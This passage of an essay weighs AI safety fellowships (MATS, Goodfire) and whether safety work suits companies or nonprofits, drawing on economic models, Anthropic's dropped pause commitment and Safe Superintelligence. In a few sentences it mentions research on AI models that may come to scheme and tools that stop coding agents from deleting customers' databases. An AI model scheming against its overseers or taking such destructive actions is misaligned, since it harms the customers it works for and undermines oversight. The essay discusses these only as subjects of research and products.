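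Thomas-Walters proposes that each programme compare what became of the applicants just below its cut-off with what became of the fellows just above it. This would not require changing the programmes. The about 63 people on MATS's waiting list in summer 2026 would be an obvious comparison group. Whether someone works in the field is usually public, but she warns that programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications for research.

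When another commenter suggested admitting some applicants at random, Kidd objected that mentors would not accept fellows they had not chosen, that the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear, and that there may be only a few years before AI matches human abilities. These practical objections to a lottery are fair, but as Thomas-Walters answered, they mostly don't apply to a study of past applicants, which would not delay any fellows.

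The small size of the groups is a harder problem. If about 70 percent of both fellows and near misses end up in the field, a comparison of 60 people with 60 others has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, so it could easily miss the 15-point difference in the example above. Combining five such comparisons would reduce the margin to about 7 points, which is one reason Thomas-Walters wants the programmes to pool their data.

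A near-miss study could also overlook the people who matter most. A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good wrote that it runs mainly for the best three participants in a group of 15, who may achieve more than the other twelve together. Nobody just below the cut-off resembles them. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. But this is not always true. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without it, and one such organisation could justify the cost of many ordinary placements. This is his own judgement, but he is better placed than most to make it. A near-miss study would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but would be little help in deciding whether MATS should exist.

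### What a newcomer gains and risks

A company can teach engineering habits that are hard to pick up alone. Software that customers use has to keep working, and a fellow who helps maintain it will learn to test code and to read code that other people wrote. Product work can therefore be part of a fellow's training, as long as the fellow also gets to do some research.

A bigger risk is finishing with no public work to show. Goodfire offers co-authorship of published research only "in some cases", and its fellows may build a product or infrastructure instead. Someone who wants to apply to a university or nonprofit next should agree with the company on a public result before starting. Applicants may also want to ask about non-disparagement terms, which Goodfire's critics said it had used with employees.

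A three-month fellowship will usually end before the company runs out of money, so the risk lies in the permanent job that may follow. Conjecture changed direction in November 2022, the same month it published its assessment of Refine. The change could have left a new interpretability researcher without a supervisor within a year of joining, with few publications and shares worth little.

MATS gives fellows a wider choice of mentors and subjects, and they normally work on research they can publish. MATS says that over 80 percent receive a further 6 to 12 months of funding, at $7,680 a month for the autumn 2026 group. That is less than half the rate Anthropic pays its fellows, but the extra months give MATS fellows time to finish a paper. A mentor may offer only an hour a week, so fellows who need daily guidance will depend on research managers and each other.

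A nonprofit such as MATS also has no jobs to offer most of its fellows. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, while the field is mainly short of experienced mentors, managers and grantmakers. For junior researchers, the extension may end before a suitable job appears. Those who have worked as engineers or managers elsewhere could have better prospects, and some might do better to apply directly for a job than to spend three months earning another credential.

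## The arguments for and against doing safety research in a company

A former fellow who starts an organisation has to choose between a company and a nonprofit. Kat Woods, who has founded nonprofits and gives career advice on AI safety, tells people to try a nonprofit first. She would turn to investors mainly when the few grantmakers who can afford the work have refused. The forum post *Don't default to nonprofit*, written mainly by Carol, advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. It recommends taking their money if they can, and relying on donations only for work that nobody can pay for.

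Most people who argue for companies have a stake in the debate. Carol's co-author works on Manifund, the platform through which Seldon raises money, and was having trouble getting grants for two other projects. Mawby and Landes, whose essay BlueDot Impact published, both have ties to safety startups. Geoff Ralston, who wrote *How profits can drive AI safety*, founded SAIF, a fund that invests in safety companies and backs Apollo. The fullest reply to Carol came from an employee of Longview, a grantmaker. Grantmakers also have something to lose, because founders who can raise money elsewhere don't need their approval.

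### Money that would not have gone to safety

Venture capital is more plentiful than grant money, and some supporters of safety companies argue that raising it also takes less money away from other safety work. A grantmaker that cares about AI safety would otherwise have funded another safety project, while an ordinary investor would have funded an unrelated startup. Suppose the grantmaker's next-best project is 80 percent as useful. A nonprofit that receives $10 million from the grantmaker then adds the equivalent of $2 million in new safety spending. A company that raises $10 million from ordinary investors and spends 40 percent of it on useful safety work adds $4 million.

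This calculation leaves out the supply of researchers. A company that hires researchers away from nonprofits doesn't enlarge the field, and experienced researchers are harder to find than money. Mawby and Landes accept in the BlueDot Impact essay that part of their case assumes companies bring new people into the field. The advantage also shrinks if the money comes from a fund like Ralston's, which would otherwise have backed a different safety company.

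Carol also argues that companies grow more easily, because they can sell shares and reinvest their revenue. However, they give up tax-deductible donations. At a tax rate of 37 percent, a deduction gives a nonprofit 1 / (1 − 0.37) − 1, or 59 percent, more money at the same cost to the donor. Carol thinks an extra 10 percent chance of growing tenfold is worth far more than that. That chance raises the expected size by 0.1 × 9, or 90 percent, which is more than 59 percent but not overwhelmingly more. If only half of what the larger company does serves its purpose, the expected gain falls to 0.1 × 4, or 40 percent, which is less than the gain from the deduction.

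Both sides expect much more philanthropic money, but Carol and the co-author doubt that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow as fast. The co-author complains that grantmakers tend to ask why somebody else isn't paying, which can delay a project for months, while investors compete to get into a promising funding round. The Longview employee replies that funders with plenty of money and too few good projects have less reason to wait for each other, so it may soon be easier than ever to start an ambitious nonprofit. Carol is unsure, because a bigger budget won't make grantmakers faster if they are slow for fear of funding something harmful. Resolution got its $160 million grant quickly, which supports the Longview employee's view, but that grant was exceptional.

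### What customers can tell a company

Dave Orr, who has worked at private companies and with charities' boards and funders, replied to Woods with the same argument about feedback that Mawby and Landes make. He thought nonprofits learn especially slowly because their results are hard to measure and funding decisions happen roughly once a year.

Woods thinks direction matters more than speed. Grantmakers usually want to improve the world, even if their judgement is imperfect, whereas customers want to solve their own problems. The discussion under her post turned to tests of AI models. A test that no developer adopts achieves nothing, so selling a test and improving safety seem to go together. But a popular test may still miss the extreme risks and create a false sense of progress.

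Both points are correct. Sales are good evidence that people will use a test but poor evidence that it measures the right thing. For example, Irregular's customers valued its reports while its test environments were connected to the internet. Customer feedback helps most when a sound method already exists and the difficulty is getting people to adopt it.

Mawby and Landes go further in the BlueDot Impact essay and call mission drift a benefit when the original mission was bad. A founder with a useless product should change it. But customers also refuse to buy products that would mostly protect other people, and a founder can't tell from a lost sale alone whether the product is useless or mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

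They also argue that companies fail visibly, by running out of money, while a grant-funded project can fail without anyone noticing or learning from it. One reply to Orr was that a failed nonprofit usually does nothing, whereas a typical AI company may make the danger slightly worse. Outsiders also don't always learn much from a company's failure. For example, they still can't tell how Conjecture paid its bills in its last few years.

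### Shares for staff and influence on the industry

Shares help companies recruit, but the Longview employee pointed out that nonprofits can pay well too, citing the Gates Foundation's chief executive, who earns $1.7 million a year. The main difference is that no nonprofit can make a successful founder extremely rich. Carol's co-author thinks this matters because shares record who created an organisation's value, and because rich founders can back new projects, as AE Studio's writers had also argued. The Longview employee doubted that pay is a good record of anyone's contribution, because chief executives often earn vastly more than senior engineers who may have done more, and the boards that set their pay mostly look at profit.

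Owning shares also changes what employees want. An employee with half a percent of a company that sells for $700 million receives up to $3.5 million. If the company remains a respected research group of thirty people and nobody ever buys it, the shares are worth almost nothing. Founders can therefore expect some of the same pressure from employees as from investors.

Mawby and Landes argue that a company can improve AI safety without waiting for a developer to act. They compare AI systems to card payments, where shops, payment processors and card networks can all stop a suspicious transaction before the bank releases the money. A request to an AI system may likewise pass through filters, routing software and monitoring tools before it reaches a model, and a company can sell one of these layers. Mawby and Landes add that governments can more easily require a protection that businesses can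 already buy.

The historical examples are less helpful. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seat belt, and WhatsApp added strong encryption to a messaging service people already used. Both firms had large businesses selling something else. These examples show that a powerful company can spread a safety improvement, but a safety startup must first become powerful, and its investors may not want it to give away its best invention.

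### Product work, secrecy and speed

Hobbhahn warned Ho that research can turn into product work through a series of reasonable decisions. Mawby and Landes reply that researchers on grants also have bad incentives, such as to please grantmakers, publish at prestigious conferences and build empires. The comparison is fair, but a nonprofit's researchers usually publish something other people can use, even when they chose the topic to impress a conference.

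A company has reasons to keep its findings private. Mawby and Landes answer that the alternative to private research is often no research at all, and that companies sometimes publish anyway. The first point depends on whether a grant was available. If a philanthropist would have paid the same people to do the same work in public, the field loses whatever findings the company keeps private.

A commenter on their essay objected that safety tools speed up AI development. The commenter thought that AI's unreliability is one of the few things slowing it down, and that developers will treat any new alignment technique as permission to go faster. A reply said that developers race because of money and national security, and would do so without the technique. AE Studio's writers had similarly called the extra effect negligible.

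But Ralston presents faster adoption as a reason to invest. He compares AI safety with air travel and cybersecurity, where safety made people willing to use a technology, and expects safety companies to enable the growth that AI's enthusiasts want. If he is right, the commenter's worry is partly right. The worry also applies to nonprofits, since anyone can use a published technique for free, but a company has more reason to look for techniques that make AI more useful, because customers will pay for them.

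### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

Economists have studied these problems in hospitals, schools and industrial laboratories. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why anyone would buy from an organisation without owners. One of his examples was a charity that sends food abroad. Donors can't see whether the food they paid for arrived, so an owner could keep some of their money unnoticed. Because a nonprofit may not distribute profits, its managers gain less by cheating, and donors have some reason to trust it. Hansmann also recognised that the same rule makes it harder for nonprofits to raise capital and gives them less reason to keep costs down.

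Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the idea into a model in *Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). Suppose an assessor has agreed a fee and could skip $200,000 worth of checks without the buyer noticing. A company's owner can pocket the whole sum. A nonprofit's director can only spend it on things like a nicer office, which might be worth 30 cents on the dollar to the director, or $60,000. If sloppy work would bother either of them as much as losing $100,000, the owner skips the checks and the director does not. In general, a manager cuts corners when

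*d* × *s* > *b*,

where *s* is the saving, *b* is the manager's discomfort in money terms, and *d* is the fraction of the saving's value that the manager can enjoy. For an owner, *d* is 1. Buyers who understand this will pay a nonprofit more, so even a fairly selfish founder may do better by starting one.

The model has two weaknesses when applied to AI assessment. First, a director who prefers a bigger team to a bigger salary may have a *d* close to 1, which is the empire-building that Mawby and Landes describe. Second, the developer pays for the assessment but the public relies on the result, so a developer in a hurry has no reason to pay extra for an honest assessor unless a regulator, an insurer or its own customers insist on one.

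### Measuring research and capturing its value

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, including teachers whose pay depends on test scores. These teachers will spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which are harder to measure.

A bonus for product work can likewise draw a researcher away from safety research. Suppose she values an hour of safety research at $40 for its own sake and an hour of product work at $20, and both are equally tiring. On a flat salary, she chooses research. A bonus of $30 per hour of product work raises its value to her to $50, so she switches. The company can't fix this with a matching bonus for good safety research if nobody can tell for years which research was good. In the model, the best bonus for the measurable task,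 here product work, may therefore be zero.

Holmström and Milgrom also recommended giving easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others. Conjecture and Apollo both promised something like this when they said product teams would be separate from research. A separate team protects researchers' time but not their department's budget, because investors can measure revenue every month and have no comparable figure for safety.

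Richard Nelson explained why companies do too little basic research in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Nobody knows in advance where such research will lead, and much of its value goes to people outside the company. Suppose a project costs $2 million and would be worth $10 million to everyone who used the results, but the company could earn only $1.5 million from it after publication. The company would lose $500,000, so it wouldn't do the research. If it could earn $2.5 million by keeping the results secret, it would go ahead, but the other users would get nothing.

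In this example Mawby and Landes are right that secret research is better than none. A $2 million grant to a nonprofit would be better still, because everyone could use the results. A grant of slightly more than $1 million to the company, on condition that it published, would also be better, because publishing would then be more profitable than secrecy. Few people in the debate discuss this option, although Apollo already uses philanthropic money for some of its research.

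Nelson thought firms with many different products would do more basic research, because they were more likely to have a use for whatever they discovered. This suggests that Google or Anthropic has more reason to pay for basic safety research than a startup with one product.

### Which work suits a company

A tool that stops coding agents from deleting a customer's database is a good product for a safety company. The customer suffers the loss, usually notices it, and can compare how often it happens with and without the tool. The seller can charge a subscription and keep its code private without withholding an important discovery from others. Some buyers will still choose badly, but they have a strong incentive to learn from their mistakes.

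Research on how scheming might arise in future models is a poor fit for a company because customers won't ask for it. Scheming has not yet harmed anyone, the results may be impossible to judge for years, and every developer can use a published explanation without paying. Apollo does this research anyway, and can continue for as long as donors, patient investors or a profitable product pay for it.

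Independent assessment of a developer's models suits a company in some ways and a nonprofit in others. A company can make money from it because developers can pay for it. But the public has to trust an examination it can't repeat, which is Hansmann's reason for preferring a nonprofit. A company can partly make up for this with strict rules on investment and publication, like Apollo's. Carol's question about whether anyone can pay would not distinguish this work from a database monitor, so founders should also ask whether the person paying can tell good work from bad.

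Insurance could make more kinds of safety work suitable for companies. SAIF has invested in the AI Underwriting Company, which writes insurance standards for AI agents. An insurer that relies on a bad standard loses money when customers make claims, so it has a reason to check the standard carefully even if the victims are strangers. That incentive fails for disasters larger than the insurer could pay for. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with misaligned systems that threaten human existence, and he wants public money to fund work on that problem.

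### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's October share prospectus, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion. No nonprofit has received anything close to this. It is unclear how much goes to safety research, but even 1 percent would be $1.4 billion, nearly nine times Resolution's grant. Most of the rest pays for building and selling more powerful AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a management professor, as saying that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

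Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models got ahead of the safeguards, in the original wording reported by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. It instead provides for a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review.

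Firstpost reports that Anthropic gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons for changing its policy. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an unsigned web page, Anthropic argues in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. This argument is serious, because if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones may take its customers and staff. But every developer in a race can make the same argument, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. A promise to pause makes a difference only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage.

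Anthropic had always been free to change its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its own list, it issued three more versions by 26 May. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable.

This supports the critics who expect companies to drop safety commitments that hurt their business, but it isn't evidence that investors forced the change. Anthropic blames its rivals, and its founders have much control over the company. Under the share structure in the prospectus, public shareholders will have no say in how the company is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Even founders who can outvote shareholders still face pressure from competitors with better models. A small firm that sells monitoring is less exposed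 to this pressure because it has no frontier model to pause.

Anthropic has also resisted pressure at least once, when it kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance after the American defence department demanded their removal, with a $200 million contract at stake. The contract was worth about 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue that the Los Angeles Times reports for the first half of 2026, but the department also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could have cost it much more. Anthropic has a mixed record by the standard of the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test of such a company comes when public benefit is costly.

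Anthropic's influence on the industry is easier to defend. Mowshowitz credits its original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and lawmakers in California and New York later wrote the idea of a safety framework into law. Those laws remain in place whatever Anthropic does with its own policy. A small nonprofit probably could not have persuaded these companies in the same way, because it would not have been competing with them.

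Anthropic could also pay for other people's safety work. ABC News reports that it has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If the company were worth $1 trillion, that 5 percent would be $50 billion, though the fund may support many causes besides AI safety. Carol makes a similar argument, citing Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune has paid for much of the field. But that example supports getting rich and donating the money, which Moskovitz could do without Facebook doing any safety research.

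### Safe Superintelligence, a company without customers

Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without having to sell anything. Singh reported a total of $8 billion, of which Nvidia supplied $5 billion, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave a total of $7 billion in August. Singh's total is fifty times Resolution's grant. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, the company had about 20 employees when investors valued it at $30 billion. It had said it would not release a product before it reached superintelligence.

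Having no customers spares researchers at a company like this from distraction, but makes it harder for them to learn that something is useless. Carol acknowledges that a company without revenue loses this feedback and depends on investors' trust instead of grantmakers'. These investors are betting largely on Sutskever's reputation, much as a foundation might, but they expect a financial return. At the later valuation of $32 billion that Singh reports, a tenfold return would require the company to be worth at least $320 billion, which it won't achieve by publishing good alignment research.

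The field has seen very little in return so far. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, said in August that the company had published no research in two years. Job candidates have to put their phones in a signal-blocking box before entering the office, according to JNS. Secrecy may be wise if the research is dangerous, but outsiders can't tell how much of the $8 billion pays for safety and how much for capability, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as new money for safety. Some of it will go on computing. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects Nvidia's investment to give it ten times as much computing power within a year. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it may get part of its money back as revenue.

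The company may not stay free of products. 机器之心 reported that the investor Gavin Baker said the company planned to release its first model in August. It is unclear whether it has done so. Releasing an ordinary model would depart from the original plan, but it would give outsiders their first chance to test the company's work.
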